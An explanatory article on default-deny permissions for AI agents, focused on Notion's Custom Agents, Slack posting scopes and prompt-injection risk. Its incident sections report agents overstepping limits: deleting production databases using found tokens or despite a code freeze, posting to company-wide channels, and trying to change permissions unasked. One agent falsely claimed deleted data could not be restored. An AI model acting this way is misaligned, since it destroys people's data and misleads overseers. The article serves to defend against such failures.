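# Null-first permissions for AI agents: starting with no access and granting it page by page

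## What it means for an agent to start with no access

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that read or change data. One tool might search a company's documents, and another might post a message to a chat channel. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to do a task and which tools to use. How much good or harm an agent can do depends partly on the model and partly on what its permissions let its tools access. Under null-first permissions, a new agent has no access until people add individual pages, files or channels. Some platforms work this way, while on others the agent can immediately use everything its user can open.

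Null-first permissions apply default-deny, the rule that a system refuses any access nobody has granted, to a newly created agent. "Null-first" is not a standard term, and security writers usually just say default-deny. Notion, which makes a shared workspace for documents and databases, uses "build-from-nothing" for its Custom Agents, to which people grant access page by page. "Zero standing permissions" is a related but stricter rule because it also limits how long access lasts, whereas a null-first agent may keep its grants for years. *Zero Standing Permissions for AI Agents*, a post from the access-control vendor Permit.io, defines it to mean that an agent holds no permanent authority over sensitive tools or data, receives access for one task, and loses it automatically when the task ends or the time runs out.

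### How software decides

A request to an access system specifies a principal (who is asking), a resource, and an action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person or a program. An agent can have its own entry in the system's records, or it can act under the identity of the person who uses it.

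A stored permission has to specify both the resource and the action. In Microsoft Graph, the interface through which applications access mail, files and user records in Microsoft's cloud, each permission's name combines a resource, an operation and, usually, a constraint. For example, Group.Create lets an application create groups but not modify or delete any, and Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy lets it manage only applications that it created or owns.

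AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes how Amazon's cloud platform handles a request. AWS first authenticates the principal, checking that it is who it claims to be. It then uses the details of the request to find the policies that apply, and evaluates them. Policies can contain statements that allow an action and statements that deny one, and a denial overrides any permission. If no statement allows or denies a request, as with a new agent that has been granted nothing, AWS refuses it. This is called an implicit denial. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives the example of a policy that allows actions whose names begin with Get or List. A principal with only this policy can view information but can't create a new policy, even though no statement forbids it. The account's root user is an exception and has full access from the start, because otherwise nobody could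 grant the first permissions.

### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder call the rule of refusing access by default "fail-safe defaults" and credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that in a large system people will give some objects too little thought. If the system works from a list of what to refuse, a forgotten object stays open, and the gap can last a long time because ordinary users do not test for access they should not have. If it works from a list of what to permit, a forgotten object stays closed, and whoever needs it soon complains. For example, an administrator who forgets to grant an agent the page of meeting notes may notice when the agent cannot find them, but one who forgets to exclude the page of salaries may not notice until the agent quotes a salary.

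Least privilege is separate from fail-safe defaults and concerns how much access to grant. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege. A system can follow one principle without the other. If an agent starts with no access and an administrator then grants it the whole workspace in one click, the default was fail-safe, but the agent now has far more access than least privilege allows.

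In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder call for complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object, even if it has allowed an earlier one. They also call for psychological acceptability, which means that people must find the mechanism easy enough to apply routinely and correctly. Granting an agent access page by page makes that requirement harder to meet. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings that a design needs a second look, not as absolute rules.

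### Why agents fit these principles badly

Least privilege is workable for an ordinary program because the program does much the same things every time it runs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android phone apps. An Android app generally serves one purpose, so its developer can pick permissions from a fixed set and present them to the user at installation. Anyone who doubts that the app needs a permission can analyse its code. An agent instead acts on requests in ordinary language, and each request may be quite different from the last. There is no single-purpose app to analyse and no app developer to pick the permissions.

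In one worked example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to say that the job is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. That policy is easy to state, but nobody could have written it before the request came in. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the system could erase the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and derive a new policy from scratch, which is safe but throws away useful work. Or it could extend the old policy while text from strangers is already in the context and may influence the result. Issue 745 may also depend on another issue, which a good summary would cover even though the user didn't mention it.

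The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats least privilege for AI agents as an open question. In NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is still reviewing feedback as it arrives (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

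The principles may still be right for agents. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, agree that static, hand-written access policies quickly become inadequate when an agent's plan changes with each new fact, and conclude that software should generate the policy as the work goes on. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, even sees agents as easier to limit by task than people. Organisations gave employees access by role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text that another program can read, so limits for each task become enforceable. In practice, Noyan writes, companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials that covers everything its role might need.

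Whether Noyan's optimism is justified depends on how well software can predict what a task requires, which is an empirical question. Null-first platforms mostly avoid this question by having whoever sets up the agent guess what access it will need and grant more when that isn't enough.

### Three ways to calculate an agent's access

Let U be the set of resources the current user can access, and G the set people have granted the agent. Products combine these sets in different ways.

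An agent that acts as the user can reach whatever the user can reach (U). Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* describes Notion's general assistant this way, as acting "as you" and seeing only what you can see. An agent with its own access, such as one of Notion's Custom Agents, can reach whatever it has been granted (G), no matter who is using it. Under the overlap rule, the agent can reach only what is in both sets (G ∩ U).

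Microsoft's platform offers both of the rules that use G, and the Files.Read.All permission shows how they differ. An application that holds it as an "application permission", with no user signed in, can read any file in the organisation. If the permission is "delegated", the application acts on behalf of a user and can read only the files that user can already open. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* illustrates the delegated case with a Venn diagram, in which the intersection is the effective permission.

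A null-first agent starts with an empty G, so its reach is also empty under both own access and the overlap rule. An agent that acts as the user has all of U from its first day, because G does not affect its reach.

In a hypothetical workspace of 1,000 pages, Dana can open 400 and wants an agent to do a task that requires 3 of them. If the agent acts as Dana, it can reach all 400, which is 397 more than the task requires. If somebody grants it exactly those 3 pages, it can reach only those 3 under either own access or the overlap rule.

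Suppose one of the 3 pages has 40 subpages, none of them needed for the task. Most document systems have some form of page inheritance, where a grant on a page, folder or site also covers what is beneath it, so G grows from 3 pages to 43. If colleagues have closed 15 of the subpages to Dana, she can open the other 25, and the overlap rule gives 3 + 25 = 28 pages. Her own total is still 400, since it already included those 25.

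| Rule (invented figures) | Reach | Three pages granted | One of the three has 40 subpages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as the user | U | 400 | 400 |
| Own access | G | 3 | 43 |
| Overlap rule | G ∩ U | 3 | 28 |

Because of inheritance, grants that matched the task exactly now cover 43 pages, 40 of them surplus. That is still about a ninth of what the agent would reach by acting as Dana. An administrator should worry more that the person who made the grants chose three pages and may well believe that the agent has only three. Security writers use the term "effective permissions" for the access that remains once a system has applied inheritance and every other rule. NHIMG's *Effective Permissions*, a glossary entry on machine identities, warns that an assignment can look narrower than its effect. If the system works out inheritance afresh at each request, and a colleague adds ten subpages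 next month, G will also rise to 53 without anyone granting anything.

The example depends on somebody having granted the right pages, which the formulas do not guarantee. If the agent is granted the entire workspace, it can reach 1,000 pages with own access, 600 more than Dana can open. With the overlap rule it can reach 400, the same as if it acted as her. Microsoft's Selected permissions, which cover one site, list or file at a time, exist to keep G small. A different problem arises if one of the 3 needed pages is outside Dana's 400. With own access, the agent finishes the task but may show her material from a page she cannot open. With the overlap rule, it reaches only 2 of the 3 pages and may not be able to finish. No setting avoids both outcomes, and which is worse depends on the page.

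### Limits and instructions

These counts describe what the access system permits, not what the model is instructed to do. If Dana's agent acts as her and is instructed to use only the three pages, it may well comply nearly always, but it can still reach all 400.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the difference matters because access checks in an ordinary operating system are deterministic, while a model obeys only with some probability. The operating system gives the same answer to the same request, and engineers can sometimes prove that it will. In their hypothetical example, a model acting as guard correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, and attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and a real attacker would search for wording that works rather than choose attempts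 at random. If the agent holds no credential for a page, the quality of its reasoning makes no difference, which is Noyan's main argument for withholding access in advance.

An enforced limit restricts which pages an agent can access but not what it does with that access, so an agent allowed to edit three pages can still ruin all three.

Instructions are weakest when the agent reads text that other people wrote. A prompt injection is text of this kind that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes malicious content that enters through untrusted text or data and is meant to override what the AI was told to do, for instance to extract private data. Developers cannot have agents ignore every instruction they come across, because an agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, and that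 is also outside text that changes its behaviour.

Security engineers knew about a related problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. It arises when someone without access to a resource gets a program with legitimate access to use it for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory to keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the billing information was lost when the compiler overwrote the file.

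Hardy traced the fault to the compiler, which had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to specify which to use for which file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file unless the user already held that ticket.

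An agent with its own access is in the compiler's position whenever someone asks it about a page they cannot open. Dana could use it to learn what is in the 15 subpages closed to her. The overlap rule prevents this because the system checks her permissions as well as the agent's. The rule protects less against a prompt injection that takes effect while Dana is using the agent, because the resulting requests carry her identity and pass the check. Whoever wrote the hidden text could then target 28 pages, compared with 43 if the agent used its own access and 400 if it acted as her.

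## Notion's Custom Agents: access granted page by page

Notion's Custom Agents have their own access (G in the formulas above). Notion released them as a beta on 24 February (Notion, 2026). Two months later, Notion's *What's New* reported that teams had created more than a million.

A Custom Agent does recurring work for a team, such as writing a weekly report or sorting feedback. According to Notion's *What are Custom Agents?*, it can run on a schedule or in response to an event, such as when somebody adds a page to a database. Giving the agent its own access suits this work because a run scheduled for midnight has no current user. The overlap rule would have no U to compare with the grants unless Notion chose someone to stand in for the user.

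Suppose that Dana, whose workspace has 1,000 pages, wants an agent to summarise customer complaints every Monday, and that the job requires three pages.

### Why Notion limits access outside the model

In February 2026, Notion engineers Keenan and Brackett explained the company's reasons for the design in *How we built security into Custom Agents*. They point out that most agents serve a single user and have the same permissions as that user, but an agent that works for a whole team has different needs. They write that letting such an agent do everything is dangerous and that letting it do nothing is rarely useful.

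Keenan and Brackett put the limits in the access-control software because they did not want to "leave safety to the model's decision-making". Personal assistants often start with broad access and rely on written safety instructions. But a model can work from only so much text at once, so during a long task the software around it may compress earlier text into a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "never delete a page". Keenan and Brackett also call prompt injection an unsolved problem and assume that some attacks will get past Notion's defences. The grants still limit what an attacker can reach when that happens.

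Notion warns in *Custom Agents security features* that smaller models may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, and it suggests a larger one for work with sensitive data or untrusted content. An agent can still damage the pages it is allowed to edit, so it must get confirmation from one of its owners before doing anything it considers risky. It must also ask before opening a web address that it generated itself and that wasn't in the original prompt.

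Notion tested Custom Agents with its own staff and outside customers before the launch. By the end of this alpha test, it had more than 3,000 agents internally, and customers had created more than 25,000. Starting an agent with no access can't prevent people from granting it too much. The first internal versions encouraged people to do this without understanding the consequences, and some agents posted to a company-wide Slack channel.

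### What a new agent can reach

Dana creates her agent from Notion's sidebar. She can describe the job in a chat, pick a template or start with a blank agent. If she uses the chat or a template, Notion AI drafts the instructions, access and triggers (the schedule or events that start a run), and she reviews the draft before saving it. With a blank agent, she decides the access herself. A creator who saves the draft without reading it has in effect let a model choose the pages. That fits poorly with Keenan and Brackett's argument, although people can still check the list of pages later.

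Keenan and Brackett write that agents start without access to "most" resources, but then explain this as having no permission to read, write or interact with anything. They name no exceptions, and Notion's overview, sharing and security help pages don't list any page or database that every new agent can read.

Web access may be an exception, because each agent has a switch for it and Notion does not state whether the switch is on or off in a new agent. An agent must also be able to read its own instructions, which Notion seems to store as a page, since duplicating an agent copies them into a new page. A duplicated agent also starts with some of the original's grants. On this evidence, a new blank agent can read none of the workspace's existing pages, but its creator would have to check the switch to know whether it can access the web.

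### Granting pages and databases

Dana opens the agent's settings and adds the three pages under "Tools and access". She could also start from a page. Notion's *Custom Agents sharing & permissions* explains how to open the page's share menu, search for the agent by name and add it like a person.

Linking to a page in an agent's instructions doesn't give the agent access to that page. If Dana writes "follow our style guide" and links to the guide, the agent can't read it until she adds it under "Tools and access". Embedding an agent's chat window in a page doesn't give the agent access to that page either. People will make mistakes with both rules, but they are the harmless kind that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, where the agent does its job badly and Dana finds out why.

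For each page or database, she chooses view, comment or edit access. Her options depend on her own access to the page.

| Dana's access to the page | Levels she can grant the agent |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| View, comment or edit, without Full Access | View |
| Full Access | View, comment or edit |

Full Access is the Notion level that includes the right to share a page. Someone who can edit a page but not share it can therefore give the agent only read access. Without this rule, Dana could give an agent edit access to a page she can only read and then have the agent make changes for her.

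The rule applies to each grant separately, so it does not limit the agent's total access to what any one person can open. Suppose Dana lets Omar, a colleague in the legal department, edit the agent's settings, and he adds five pages that she can't open. Both of them followed the rule, but the agent can now reach eight pages and Dana can open only three of them.

Notion also has a setting that gives an agent much wider, view-only access. The creator must explicitly switch it on and accept a warning. Notion describes this as access to all pages in a workspace on its sharing page, but labels the option "Pages shared with everyone" in its overview. These are probably the same setting. If so, the agent still can't reach private pages, and its access depends on how many pages colleagues share with everyone. In a workspace where 250 of the 1,000 pages are open to everyone, Dana's agent would go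 from 3 pages to at least 250. It could quote from the pages it gained but not change or delete them. On the sharing page, Notion advises against workspace-wide access, while in the overview it offers the option to people who want "broad coverage".

### Whether a grant covers subpages

Notion's help pages on Custom Agents do not explain whether access to a page extends to its subpages. They state that an agent inherits no permissions from its creator or users, but that rule does not cover inheritance between pages.

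Each row in a Notion database is itself a page, and Notion warns that an agent may see more rows than the person asking it a question. Giving an agent access to one database can therefore give it access to many pages, presumably including those that people add later.

A grant on an ordinary page probably covers its subpages too. Notion compares adding an agent to adding a person, and a person given access to a page normally gets its subpages as well, unless somebody has restricted them. If agents follow the same rule, Dana's three grants in the earlier example could cover 43 pages, because one of the three pages had 40 subpages. An edit grant on that page would then let the agent rewrite 40 pages that Dana never selected.

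An agent appears in the share menu of every page it can access. To find out whether access to a parent page extends to its subpages, Dana can grant the agent access to the parent page and look for the agent in a subpage's share menu.

### Who can use the agent and change its grants

Notion keeps a second set of permissions for the people who use the agent. Someone with "Can view and interact" can ask it questions and read its settings, including the list of pages it can access. Someone with "Can edit" can also change the instructions, add or remove pages, and read everyone's chats with the agent. Only people with "Full access" can share the agent with others. Sharing needs care because users can learn things through the agent from pages they can't open themselves.

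A person can hold several of these roles at once, whether directly, through a group or through a grant to the whole workspace. According to *Update a custom agent's sharing permissions*, in Notion's developer documentation, the most permissive role applies. If Dana gives the whole workspace "Can edit" and then sets Omar to "Can view and interact", Omar can still edit. Under Amazon's rule, a denial overrides any permission, so she could make an exception for him. In Notion, she has to lower the role for the whole workspace and then raise it for the people who need more.

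Connections to other products have a stricter rule. Only the person who connected Slack to the agent can add channels or widen what the agent may do there. Other editors can remove the connection, but they have to reconnect Slack themselves to change the settings. For tools connected through MCP, the common standard for linking agents to outside tools, Notion can restrict which tools an agent uses but not which resources each tool reaches.

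A colleague who may only use Dana's agent can still duplicate it, if the workspace lets them create agents, and they then control the copy. Notion checks the colleague's own permissions and leaves out any page or database they can't open. Otherwise, the colleague could get around all these rules by writing new instructions for an agent that reads pages closed to them, and Dana would not see the chats. Tool connections such as Slack do not carry over either.

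A newer feature makes it harder to tell how many pages an agent can draw on. Dana can add other Custom Agents under "Tools and access", and her agent can then hand parts of a job to them. Suppose her agent has access to three pages and can call an agent that has access to fifty. Under Notion's general rule, a Custom Agent answers with its own access, whoever triggered it. If that also holds between agents, Dana's agent can request material from all fifty pages, though its settings list only three pages and one agent. Notion recommends giving each called agent only the access it needs.

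### When people object, lose access or leave

Custom Agents appear in share menus, so people can see that an agent has access to their page even if nobody told them. Someone with Full Access to the page can also see the agent's access level and remove the agent with immediate effect, even without access to the agent itself. However, the page's owners can do this only after the agent has been given access. A person needs only view access to a page to grant view access, so Omar could add a page to the agent without asking the page's owner. The owner would have to open the share menu to notice, and Notion does not mention any notification.

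Notion also requires that at least one of the agent's editors have access to each resource connected to the agent. If all the editors lose access to a resource, the agent stops running. This is meant to prevent an "orphaned" agent from reading sensitive pages after everyone who set it up has moved on.

Suppose a manager removes Dana's access to one of the three complaint pages. If Omar can still open it, the agent keeps the access Dana granted, even though she could no longer grant it today. If the manager also removes Omar's access, the whole agent stops, including its work on the other two pages. That is inconvenient, but if Notion dropped only that page, the Monday summary might keep appearing with a third of its material missing.

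Notion does not specify what level of access the remaining editor must have. If view access is enough, an agent could keep editing a page that none of the agent's editors are allowed to edit.

A separate rule stops an agent that has had no owner for seven days. When people leave the workspace, administrators can find their agents under a "Recently Left" tab and transfer them to someone else. Notion's developer page *update agent status* lists a lack of editors and a lack of members with full access as separate reasons for a pause, so these seem to be two checks, though Notion doesn't explain how they interact. If Dana was the only owner and the only editor, her departure leaves no editor with access to any of the pages, and the editor check ought to stop the agent well before the seven days are up.

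Neither check limits how long a grant lasts. Notion describes no expiry date for page access, so while an agent has an owner and a suitable editor, its grants last until somebody removes them. A Custom Agent is null-first but does not meet the stricter standard of zero standing permissions, under which access ends with the task.

### What administrators can see and change

The agent directory lists every Custom Agent in the workspace, with its creator and when it was last active. Administrators can use it to switch off an agent's triggers, chat or editing. On the Enterprise plan, they can also change any agent's permissions or delete it, even if nobody has shared it with them. To see what an agent can reach, they can filter a separate content search to show the pages and databases shared with that agent. They can then remove the agent's access to sensitive ones.

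Notion's *Manage Custom Agents with the Admin API* describes an interface that lets Enterprise customers do much of this from their own software. A company could use it to regularly list all its agents and what each can access. According to Notion's *get workflows metadata for space*, the software can also filter agents by status, for example to find all those that stopped because they had no editor.

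On its sharing page, Notion promises an audit log with a full history of all Custom Agent actions. In the overview, where it presents the log as an Enterprise feature, it mentions only key changes to configuration and access, such as new instructions, permissions or integrations. After a leak, a record of access changes would show who granted the agent a page of salaries, but investigators would need a record of actions to learn whether the agent ever read it. Each agent also has an activity log that records what triggered each run, what the agent did and any errors.

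Administrators can also restrict who creates agents. The beta version of Notion's sharing page said that only workspace owners could create them by default, but the current version says that all workspace members can. Notion's *Update who can create agents in a space* also says that every member can create agents in a workspace that has never set a policy. The controls that Notion (2026) announced on 5 May let administrators choose which individuals or groups can create agents.

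Agents still start with no access, but by default many more people can now create them and give them access to pages. Creators can give an agent access only to pages they can open themselves, which limits the harm any one creator can cause but doesn't reduce the work of review. Notion recommends that administrators review agents regularly and remove access the agents don't need. If 200 members create two agents each, an administrator has 400 lists of pages to check.

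### Retiring an agent

When the company no longer wants the Monday summary, an administrator can turn the agent off, which stops its triggers but keeps its setup, or someone can delete it. Notion keeps a deleted agent's setup so that administrators can recover it, but does not state whether a recovered agent gets its old grants back. To be sure the access is gone, the company can revoke the agent's page grants before deleting it.

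Notion's documentation is also inconsistent about who may delete an agent. The sharing page limits deletion to people with Full access to the agent, but the *Overview* of Notion's agent programming interface, which is in public beta, requires only edit access.

### Broader scopes and missing measurements

Keenan and Brackett promised that "in the coming weeks and months" Notion would reintroduce broader permission scopes for advanced uses, subject to a workspace administrator's approval. The word "reintroduce" implies that earlier versions had them. Notion does not appear to have brought them back yet. Its current sharing page still limits workspace-wide access to viewing and describes no way to request more. Notion's *Control which AI models your agents can use* (2026) gave workspace owners control over models. Judging by their titles, the other autumn releases concern skills, context and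 cost.

Notion has published no measure of how well the permission system works. ZenML's *Building Security into AI Agents for Collaborative Workspaces* (2026), a summary by a company that makes software for machine-learning teams, notes that Keenan and Brackett don't say how many prompt injections Notion blocked or missed, or how often its warnings were false alarms. Readers can't calculate an error rate from the alpha test's 28,000 agents either, because Keenan and Brackett say only that the Slack posts happened "on several occasions" and don't say how many agents had Slack access at the time.

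The most informative figures would be how many pages each agent can reach compared with how many it opens, and how many agents have the workspace-wide setting switched on. Notion probably has this data, since its tools list each agent's access and record its runs. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether most creators choose three pages, as Dana did, or give their agents access to everything that colleagues have shared with the whole workspace.

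## Agents that posted to a company-wide Slack channel

During Notion's alpha test, agents posted several times to #general, a Slack channel that the whole company could read. Keenan and Brackett write that hundreds of people were in the channel and that the users clearly hadn't intended the posts. They don't mention an attacker or a software fault.

### How the messages reached #general

The early design of Custom Agents encouraged people to grant permissions generously, and some gave their agents broad write access to Slack. Those agents then had to choose which channel to post in. Keenan and Brackett point out that an agent could pick #general even if nobody had mentioned it, because its model has learned that every Slack workspace has one. They don't describe the agents' tasks, but a plausible case is an agent told to "share the summary with the team" that posts to a channel with hundreds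 of members when its creator meant one with eight.

An agent can easily act on such a guess in Slack. Software posts a message by calling a function named chat.postMessage. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* lists two required inputs, a channel and a token (a secret key that carries the caller's permissions). For a public channel, the caller can give either an ID such as C123456 or the channel's name. An agent is unlikely to guess the ID but can easily guess "general". Private channels are harder to post to by accident because the caller needs the ID and must be a member.

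Slack could check that the token was valid and allowed posting, but not whether the creator wanted this summary in this channel, because the posting permission wasn't tied to the task. A filter for prompt injections would not have caught the problem either.

### What Slack's permissions can limit

Slack's chat:write scope covers both new messages and replies. To send a reply, the caller puts the identifier of the message it answers in an optional field. If the field is empty, the message appears in the main channel. Slack lists no narrower scope for an app that should only reply.

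To post in public channels it hasn't joined, a new Slack app must request a second scope, described in Slack's *chat:write.public scope*. Notion's app must therefore have had this scope, already belonged to #general, or posted through a member's account. Keenan and Brackett don't say which. Without the second scope, an app can post only in channels it belongs to, which in effect gives it a channel list.

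However, that list belongs to the app, and one app may serve many agents. *Slack Connectors*, part of the documentation for Solace's agent software, warns that all agents on one connector post as the same Slack bot and can use any channel the bot belongs to. If one team adds the bot to #general for announcements, every agent on that connector can post there. Solace suggests creating separate Slack apps for agents with different needs. That would be impractical for the thousands of agents in Notion's test, so Notion has to keep a list for each agent in its own software.

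A workspace can also restrict the channel itself. Slack returns an error when someone posts to a read-only channel, or starts a new top-level message in a channel that accepts only replies. If #general had been read-only, Slack would have refused the agents' posts whatever permissions their creators had granted. But this protects only the channels that somebody remembers to restrict, the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in any list of what to refuse.

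### Reply-only access, channel lists and approval

Notion responded with a new permission called "read and reply", which lets an agent post only in threads where somebody explicitly triggered it. If a colleague calls the agent in a thread about a customer's complaint, it can answer there, but it can't start a message in #general or join another thread. The person who triggers the agent therefore chooses who will see its answer.

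Slack's scopes can't express this rule. A call to chat.postMessage can specify a thread, but it has no field for the event that started the agent's run. Notion's software has that information. Keenan and Brackett say this is partly why Notion built its own Slack connection, since most MCP connections don't natively handle triggers.

Notion doesn't say whether its agents can use reply_broadcast, an optional Slack setting that shows a thread reply to everyone in the channel. Notion may well block it, but if it doesn't, an agent triggered in #general could send its answer to the same hundreds of people.

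Reply-only access doesn't suit every job. Dana's agent, from the earlier example, summarises customer complaints every Monday. A schedule starts the run, so there is no thread to reply in. Under the rule as Keenan and Brackett describe it, the agent couldn't post the summary to Slack at all, so Dana needs a channel list instead.

Notion also lets people limit agents to chosen channels. Its *Use Custom Agents on Slack Enterprise Grid* states that on Enterprise Grid, which joins several Slack workspaces under one organisation, each agent can read and write only in the channels people allow. Notion's *Add Custom Agents to private Slack channels* (2026) says that agents can see private channels only by invitation. Notion's *Connect Discord to Custom Agents* says that on Discord, another chat service, an agent can post, reply and edit its own messages in the channels it has access to. A channel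 list would have stopped the posts to #general unless somebody had put #general on it. It doesn't stop an agent from posting too much, or posting the wrong thing, in a listed channel.

The other option is to have a person approve each post.

| Limit on the agent | Can it start a post in #general? | Can Dana's agent post its Monday summary? | Where software can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
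| Broad write access | Yes | Yes | No channel limit to enforce |
| Channel list | Only if #general is on the list | Yes, in a listed channel | Slack for each app, Notion for each agent |
| Read and reply | No | No | Notion |
| Approval before each post | Only if a person approves | Yes, after approval | Notion |

Anyone who saw "#general" in an approval prompt would have had a good chance of stopping the post, but someone has to be available to answer the prompt. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes a gateway that asks the user to approve each request an agent makes and rejects the request if no approval comes within three minutes. NewCore, the security company that runs the gateway, says that over five days it blocked all 31 attempts by two Grok Bot agents to reach services such as Gmail and Slack without their owners' approval. Xai, which makes Grok Bot, attributed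 the requests to a background check-in feature. The same gateway would reject Dana's summary if the agent tried to post it while she was asleep.

Limiting an agent to listed channels or to replies doesn't stop it from posting wrong answers. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The Information reported that the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they weren't authorised to see. Meta said that no user data was mishandled and that the agent only answered a question. A reply-only rule could have allowed the post, because it was a reply to an existing question. An approval prompt would at least have given the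 engineer a chance to read the answer before it was posted.

### Pauses and the right to widen access

Notion makes a running agent wait for an owner's confirmation before a risky action. It also uses approvals during setup. When someone configures an agent that might do something risky, a pop-up requires either a simple confirmation or an administrator's approval.

It can be hard to separate risky calls from safe ones, because a post to #general uses the same call as a post to a team's own channel, with a different channel name. Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* describes a default that is easier to apply, which requires confirmation before any tool call that isn't read-only, though people can relax it. For agents that run in the background, Notion advises testing with the most restrictive settings first and reviewing each call.

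On an existing Enterprise Grid connection, agents can only read until a workspace owner allows posting. After that, only the person who connected Slack may widen an agent's access, including from "Read Only" to "Read & Reply". Suppose Dana has connected a channel that only she can open. Omar can edit the agent, but he can't view that channel's entry. Without the rule, he could use Dana's connection to send the agent into channels that are closed to him.

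The rule doesn't cover what the agent writes, so Omar can still edit its instructions to change what it posts in the channels Dana chose.

### Deleting a message afterwards

If an agent posts something incorrect to Slack, its owner can delete the message to limit how many people see it, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, learned from an employee that one of his agents had posted his bank balances in the company's Slack. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reports that he had one Grok Bot agent with read-only access to his bank accounts and another linked to his work Slack. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that other executives could see the figures for about two hours, and that the finance agent had no Slack access but could communicate with the agent that did. According to Mint, Mac said the agent confused chat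 groups with similar names. These accounts are compatible, and if both are right, the leak required the two agents together, though neither one's permissions would have looked alarming in a review.

Notion's general assistant carries more of this risk than a Custom Agent because it acts as the user. It can post in any channel the user belongs to, usually including the company-wide one, and the message appears under the user's name. Notion warns that these posts can't be undone, although the assistant can edit them.

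### A database deleted with a valid token

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account. The agent, which ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate test environment. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. That volume held the live data. The agent looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent the command. The deletion took nine seconds.

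Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete data. He had also configured the agent with explicit safety rules, which it broke.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The two accounts differ on whether Crane could have made a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

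Even a project token would presumably have let its holder delete the database if the domains were in the same project. Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens as limiting where the holder can act, but he mentions no limit on what it can do there. The job needed a token that could only change domains.

Null-first permissions would have helped only if they had also blocked the agent's access to the file containing the token. An administrator could have reviewed every tool and page granted to the agent without learning that it could delete a database at Railway.

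Railway later recovered the data. Until then, deletions through its API had taken effect immediately, while users had 48 hours to undo deletions made in the dashboard. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. This is a better remedy than Notion's delete button, because a deleted database can be fully restored, but deleting a message doesn't help once colleagues have read it.

A similar deletion in July 2025 also violated an instruction that no permission enforced. Fortune (2025), drawing on posts by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, reported that an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the live system, but the agent evidently could still change it. It then told him he couldn't restore the data. Vanlightly recounts in a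 blog post that Lemkin tried anyway and got it back.

### Harm within a grant and escape from a limit

The agents that posted to #general and deleted these databases used access that the software recognised as valid. Narrower grants would have prevented or reduced the harm. They offer less protection when an agent bypasses the limits, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

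It isn't always obvious which kind of failure has occurred. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself, although nobody had told it to and there was no attack.

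Vuppala doesn't say whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the agent had been given far more access than its job required, much like the agents in Notion's test. If the application refused, the agent tried to exceed its authority and the limit on its access worked.

He would give the agent a connection that can check permissions but not change them. A separate service would hold the credential for making changes and act only on a recorded approval. For riskier requests, the approval should require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap, because the record is worthless if the agent can click its own approve button. Before launch, he would repeat the tester's remark about the deadline, let the agent try to grant access directly, and check that the application blocks the attempt and the user's permissions stay the same.

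## Shared agents that can see more than the person asking

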